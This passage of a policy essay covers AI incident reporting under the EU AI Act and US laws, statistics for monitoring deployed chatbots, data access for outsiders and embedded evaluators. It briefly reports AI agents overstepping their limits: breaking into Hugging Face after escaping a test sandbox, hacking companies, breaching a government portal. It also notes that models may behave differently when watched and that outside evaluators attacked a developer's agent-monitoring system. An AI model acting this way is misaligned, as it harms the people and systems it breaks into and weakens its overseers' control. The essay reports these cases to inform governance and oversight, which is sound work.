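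Their main criticism is that a company can't apply these conditions until it has investigated. Whether a model was deceptive and whether its behaviour points to a larger danger are often questions that the report itself should help to answer. A developer that investigates less thoroughly may also find less that it has to report.

OpenAI did notify the EU. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, writing that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the breach because it caused none of the four listed harms. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

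Under the Act's wording, whether a company has to report a breach could depend on what its models happened to find. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face. If any of it concerned identifiable people, the breach may have infringed their right to data protection, which is a fundamental right in the EU. The same break-in might not have been reportable if the agents had found only test answers.

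Whether the Act applies also depends on the model's status. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2 exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but a test that was meant to stay in a sandbox is hard to classify. A developer could make a stronger claim to the exemption for the internal research model that did most of the hacking than for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the case for a duty to report would have been weaker if the research model had acted alone.

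A later case shows how much discretion companies have over what they report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

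Lawyers contest whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The AI Office nevertheless sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission said it had sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

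Europe therefore did better than California in this case, because a regulator learned of the breach and could ask questions. OpenAI deserves part of the credit, because it notified the AI Office even though it was debatable whether it had to.

### How high the threshold should be

Companies have understandable reasons to want a high threshold for reporting. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes the Commission's proposed reporting form as extensive and the deadlines as short. A company that fails to comply could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and users might sue it. During an incident, a company may also need its engineers to work on the problem rather than fill in forms.

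A low threshold could overwhelm regulators too. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and a fault appears in one in 10,000, a rule requiring a report on each case would produce 10,000 reports a day, and officials could easily miss a serious one. The problem is worse if several laws require separate reports on the same event. The Commission's draft guidance is meant to limit such overlap.

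Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Other developers could use this information to prevent the next incident, but a claimant or prosecutor could also use it to build a case. If companies expect their reports to be used against them in this way, they will have lawyers write them, and regulators will learn less.

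Arnold and Llerena think the current American threshold is still much too high. A government will hear about an incident that kills 50 people whether or not the developer reports it, so a law that requires reports only after such harm adds little. They would require reports on events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or expose a failure of safety or security. The reports would also cover models that a company uses only internally, since these may be more capable than its public ones and have fewer safeguards.

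Without a duty to report, companies decide when to tell the people affected. Fischer and Presta give two examples. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a public inbox. The company later apologised for the delay. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

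Several of the objections are really about how much a company must write and how soon. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, with details after the company has dealt with the incident, and periodic reports for events that aren't urgent. Companies could combine similar cases, so the fault in the example above would produce one entry with a count instead of 10,000 reports. The current state laws require so little information that they could cover many more incidents without adding much work. The EU's longer form makes more sense for the few incidents that need a full investigation.

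These changes wouldn't remove the legal risk. Confidentiality would help, but Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to share reports with officials who can act on them, and with the public where appropriate. They criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal AI use, because a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to respond. Wider sharing gives companies more reason to word their reports cautiously.

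A lower reporting threshold would help most with events like the Hugging Face breach, where staff can see that something has gone wrong but it's unclear whether they must report it. It would help much less with a biased hiring tool or growing dependence on a chatbot, which companies find by comparing groups of people or following users over time. Among current and upcoming rules, only Article 72 comes close to requiring such monitoring, and it won't apply to most chatbots.

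## What adequate monitoring after release would require

A reporting duty works only if someone looks for failures. Adequate monitoring requires sampling what the system does, grading the sample, comparing the result with a baseline, investigating and correcting failures, and publishing the findings. Developers already do some of this with their own traffic. Doing all of it is harder, because rare failures take large samples to detect and the necessary information is spread across different companies.

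### Six kinds of monitoring

In a March 2026 report, Rao and colleagues at NIST listed what there is to monitor. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in spring 2025 with more than 200 people from companies, universities and government. The examples in this table are about an imaginary chatbot that gives health advice.

| Kind of monitoring | Example of a problem | Obstacles on NIST's list |
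|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Its advice on doses becomes outdated | Few reliable right answers to check against; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | It often fails at night | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Users stop questioning its advice | Developers know little about who the users are or what they want |
| Security | A fraudster uses it to sell fake medicines | Models may behave differently when watched |
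| Compliance | A clinic uses it in ways its terms forbid | Few organisations track such violations; rules vary between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Fewer people see a doctor in time | No agreed measures; incident logs miss harm spread over thousands of people |

Bias is not one of the six categories. It comes up under large-scale impacts, where a workshop participant asked how to tell whether an adverse event affects some groups more than others. A company that organised its teams by these categories could easily end up with no team responsible for bias.

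Flattery comes under human factors, a category that made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this category may be relatively underexplored.

Other obstacles affect all six kinds. Participants complained that there are too few trusted standards, that companies share too little, and that products change faster than people can check them. Monitoring also costs money and needs scarce experts. The list comes from notes of what participants said, so we can't tell from it how common each obstacle is, and it doesn't include a standard for how much monitoring is enough. Ziosi and colleagues published a long agenda of unsolved problems in AI risk management in April 2026, but left out monitoring and reporting to keep it manageable.

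### How much use to sample

Suppose that in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, the health chatbot tells someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor. An update then doubles the rate to 20. The number of conversations the developer must check to notice the rise is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real rise. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, *n* is about 80,000. A sample of that size would contain about 8 failures if nothing had changed and 16 if the rate had doubled, so the developer would investigate if it found 13 or more.

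The table shows how the number changes with the question, still assuming that every conversation gets the correct grade.

| What the developer wants to detect | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| A rise from 10 to 100 per 100,000 | about 3,000 |
| A rise from 10 to 20, when the old rate is known | about 80,000 |
| The same rise, when the old rate is also an estimate | about 185,000 from each version |
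| A fall from 20 back to 10 after a fix | about 100,000 |
| A rise from 10 to 20 in a group that makes up 5% of users | about 1.6 million |

The last row assumes that conversations are sampled at random from all users, and that only one in 20 comes from the group. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could supply that sample in under half an hour. A small firm with 1,000 a day would need 80 days to detect the doubling among all its users and more than four years to detect it in the group.

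Small firms therefore can't monitor everything that a large developer can, whatever the law requires. They can still catch large changes, since a tenfold rise would show up within three days. For smaller changes, the developer could combine records from many customers, but this can hide a problem that affects only one customer, as it did with pymetrics's hiring tools.

The developer needs far fewer conversations if it can sample the group directly. To study people who write in Portuguese, for example, it can pick out 80,000 conversations in Portuguese without learning anything else about the users. It can't do this for race or disability because it usually doesn't know either. One compromise is to recruit volunteers who state their background and agree to let researchers study their conversations. Volunteers may differ from other users, but what they say about their background would be more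 reliable than guesses based on names.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find organised misuse. If a gang has 500 conversations on a day when the chatbot has 100 million, a random sample of 80,000 will most likely include none of them. Investigators have to compare accounts instead, and the developer should exclude the cases they find from its failure rates.

To detect growing dependence, a developer has to follow the same users over time. It could give a new version to a random half of willing users, keep the rest on the old version and survey both halves for six months. If 1% of regular users became dependent on the old version and 1.2% on the new one, the comparison would need about 34,000 people in each half. A large chatbot company could recruit that many, but it would have to keep the old version running for longer than some models now stay on the market. Approval can also be slow.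 One participant in the NIST workshops complained that organisations can take months to approve even studies that are exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

### Why people have to check the grader

Human reviewers cannot check 80,000 conversations for every kind of failure, so a language model has to do most of the grading. A very good grader might flag 99% of real failures (its sensitivity) and pass 99.9% of harmless conversations (its specificity).

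| In a sample of 80,000 | At the old rate | After the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures that the grader flags | 8 | 16 |
| Harmless conversations that it flags | 80 | 80 |
| Total alarms | 88 | 96 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 17% |

Most of the alarms are false, as in any search for something so rare. When failures double, the total rises by only eight alarms, which could easily be due to chance. If people read every flagged conversation, they can see the rise from 8 real failures to 16. At ten minutes each, the 88 alarms would take one person about 15 hours.

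The grader's false alarm rate can also change. If a change in how users write raises it from 0.1% to 0.12% of harmless conversations, the sample will contain 16 more alarms, twice as many as a real doubling of failures would add.

Checking alarms doesn't reveal the failures that the grader missed. In this example, the grader misses about one failure per million conversations, far too few for staff to find by reading at random. Staff can instead test the grader on failures that experts have already identified and count how many it catches, though this works only for the kinds of failure included in the test.

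Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, recommend in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that a grader come from a different model family than the model it grades. Their framework uses human judgement to validate automated graders. Human experts also disagree with one another, as OpenAI found when clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers, so a developer should publish how often its reviewers agreed.

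### Comparing the result with a baseline

A chatbot's failure rate can rise because the model has become worse or because people are asking different questions. If news of a drug shortage leads more people to ask about stopping their medicine, dangerous answers will rise even if the chatbot answers each question exactly as before. The developer can separate the two causes by having the old and new versions answer the same past conversations, as OpenAI does before release. If both versions fail equally often, the increase probably comes from what people ask.

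Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect people to keep changing the questions they ask as they gain experience with a model. They think complaints and serious incidents alone are unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI in health, and they want developers to look for problems before users report them.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A developer that tracks 20 kinds of failure, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per round, should expect an average of one false alarm per round even if nothing has changed. It can repeat the check on a fresh sample before it acts, unless the possible harm is too serious to allow the delay.

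For many failures, the developer alone can't compare what the model produced with what happened afterward. It can see that its model summarised 300 job applications, but only the employer knows who got an interview. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues similarly divide monitoring in health care between the developer, which watches for changes in the system, and the hospital, which checks whether staff can use it safely. They warn that separate records may limit monitoring across the two organisations.

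Contracts could require deployers to keep records of outcomes and report suspicious patterns to the developer. Sharing totals would protect applicants' privacy better than sharing individual files. For a hiring tool, the totals should show, for each position, how many people in each group applied and how many were selected.

### Investigating and correcting failures

To explain a failure, investigators need to know which model version was running, what instructions it had, what the user asked and which tools the model used. Those records may be gone by the time anyone suspects a problem. Anthropic stores customers' prompts on its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, but it took about five months to notify officials of the visa applications that its model had submitted.

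In September 2026, GovAI recommended that rules specify which data developers must preserve. Keeping everything for years would create a privacy risk. A developer could instead delete ordinary conversations quickly, keep records of agents' actions for longer, and suspend deletion of anything related to a suspected incident.

GovAI also wants mandatory reports to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster, before anyone gets hurt. But a reporting rule has to define an incident, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Almost any wrong answer about medicine could have led to harm, so a workable rule would need examples of what to report, such as a safety filter that stops working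 for an hour or an agent that gets past a restriction.

GovAI is also concerned about attribution. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't tell whose agents had broken in. Agents could carry identifiers so that a victim knows whom to contact. But Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help others identify its user, even if the identifier doesn't contain a name. Criminals would presumably remove the identifiers, so these would help most with accidents.

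GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules don't require these investigations, nor do they require developers to share lessons routinely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a permanent investigation agency, along with mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and a channel for the public. The public channel matters because a system may harm people who have never used it.

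The main objection to candid reporting is that it exposes companies to liability. GovAI suggests that governments pilot safe harbours for companies that report early and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes a similar proposal, alongside penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A broad safe harbour could let a company escape responsibility for harm just by reporting it. A narrower rule could stop claimants from using the report as evidence but still let them sue on the basis of the conversations and the harm. That would protect companies less but be fairer to the people they harm.

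Someone must also have the authority to correct the problems that monitoring finds. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A developer can name in advance the person who may withdraw an update and set the failure rate at which that person must decide whether to do so. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o within days because it had kept that version and controlled the servers. A developer that fixes a problem only in its own app must also warn firms that use the model through its API.

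GovAI would require developers to write plans for fixing failures, and someone would check that the developers had carried them out. The check should include a new measurement. In the health chatbot example, the developer would need about 100,000 conversations to confirm that the rate had fallen back from 20 to 10.

### Letting outsiders see the records

A developer could publish its failure rates along with how much the model was used, how it defines a failure and the results of its human checks. This would reveal almost nothing about how the model works, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse. But if regulators judge a company by one number, it may define failures narrowly to improve that number. Outsiders therefore need enough access to recalculate the figures and ask questions that the company didn't choose.

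Strauss and colleagues propose a secure connection through which companies would provide three kinds of data for high-risk uses:

- event logs with added privacy protection
- traces of what the system did, step by step
- a record of each model's version, training methods and known limitations.

Together, these could let a researcher link a change in behaviour to a particular version. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

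Differential privacy would protect the logs by adding random noise to results, which hides whether a particular person's data are included. The noise can also hide failures. Under a strict setting, a common method would typically shift a count by about 14 up or down, too much to distinguish 8 failures from 16. A setting ten times looser would shift it by only about 1.4. The noise distorts large totals proportionally less than counts for small groups. It doesn't make the text of conversations safe to share, so researchers who need to read conversations would have to work on the company's premises or in a secure environment that prevents copying.

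A government that can demand chat records to look for failures might also use them to find out who has asked about abortion, asylum or a protest. An employer could use similar records to watch its staff. The law could limit regulators to records relevant to a specified failure, require a court order before they identify anyone, and forbid using monitoring records for advertising, employment decisions or immigration enforcement. Companies would also need to collect less, because a later government could change the law.

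Strauss and colleagues compare their scheme with banks' reports of suspicious transactions, but the comparison supports only part of it. Banks may not reveal even that such a report exists. That secrecy suits reporting misuse to a regulator, but it is a poor model for helping academics study bias. The proposal also assumes that outside access would be cheap because monitoring software already exists. Even if the software is ready, someone would still have to vet researchers, remove private details and answer questions about the data.

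Testers can run matched-input tests on a hiring tool without access to records, but they may need legal protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. Such conditions are sensible because a hacker could otherwise claim to be a researcher. Testers might have to register, limit how many requests they send and give the company time to fix dangerous flaws before publishing them.

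Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Automated checks would monitor the parts of a system that change quickly, and a new release or serious incident would trigger another review. Auditors would examine slower-changing matters, such as the company's safety culture, at regular intervals.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have recently let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, but evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions.

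Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than those for an earlier assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Even then, METR disagreed with the company in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but called it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

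Outsiders can test the monitoring too. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Independence is harder to judge when an evaluator is also a business partner. Anthropic is working with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

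OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of the four have published details of their pilots.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | Four months |
| Subject | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
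| Where it looks | Selected evaluations, past transcripts and a handful of models | Training, evaluations and internal use |
| Public account of limits | May report which requests for access OpenAI refused | May explain the conditions and limitations of its work |

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish results about that model, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The limit on publication would matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where an internal model did most of the hacking.

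Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed the choice of credible partners and noted nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

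For risks after release, what these pilots study matters more than how much access evaluators get. Apollo and Transluce are studying alignment, mostly in training, tests and internal use. Neither has announced plans to check whether products built on OpenAI's models treat job applicants unequally, or whether ChatGPT's regular users become more isolated. An evaluator could have an employee's laptop and still learn nothing about either question if the agreement covers only deception and loss of control. Companies could add a team with expertise in discrimination, fraud and mental health to study how customers use their models.

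### Models that run on other people's computers

All of this depends on a company keeping records, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has none. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Such a worm would send no requests to the developer's servers, so the developer would have no account to suspend.

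Matias and Zhang were responding to New York's RAISE Act, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that rules should instead depend on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. A cheap model that can make payments may be more dangerous than an expensive one that only writes text. They also want incident reports from the whole supply chain, which could include the company that hosts the model, the firm that builds an agent on it and the business that uses the agent.

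A reporting requirement would cover a hospital or bank that runs an open model on its own servers, because it can keep logs and report failures. A fair objection is that this would burden small firms. Matias and Zhang propose shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, and *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 whose duties depend on a developer's size. It is sensible to base the amount of paperwork on size, but a three-person company whose agent can empty bank accounts should still have to report any incident in which the agent does so.

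When a fraudster runs a model on their own computer, evidence of the misuse has to come from victims, banks, the police and security firms, and they may not be able to identify the model.

### Which harms each part would reveal

| Part of the system | Bias | Misuse | Slow behavioural harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of conversations | Only if users' groups are known | Common kinds, but rarely a single operation | Warning signs in single answers |
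| Searches across accounts | Little | Yes, on the developer's own servers | Little |
| Deployers' records of outcomes | Yes, if they record applicants' or patients' groups | Some | Little |
| Following users for months | Only if the study is large enough to compare groups | Little | Yes |
| Near-miss reports and investigations | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Outside tests with legal protection | Yes, with matched inputs | Yes, by attacking safeguards | Little |
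| Evaluators inside companies | Not a stated focus of the published pilots | Some, through tests of safeguards | Not a stated focus of the published pilots |

Monitoring covers misuse of hosted models best, because companies have their own reasons to look for it and investigators can search for suspicious accounts. Most proposals for new reports and investigations would also help with it. Methods for monitoring bias exist, but they depend on deployers keeping good records and on people being willing to state their race, age or disability.

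Slow behavioural harm remains the least covered. Much of it would show up only in long studies of users, which none of the main proposals for reporting or outside access would require companies to carry out. Open-weight models make the problem worse because they can run on a user's own phone. If someone talks to such a companion every night, there may be no company record of the conversations, and a doctor or a national survey is more likely to notice the effects than any developer.
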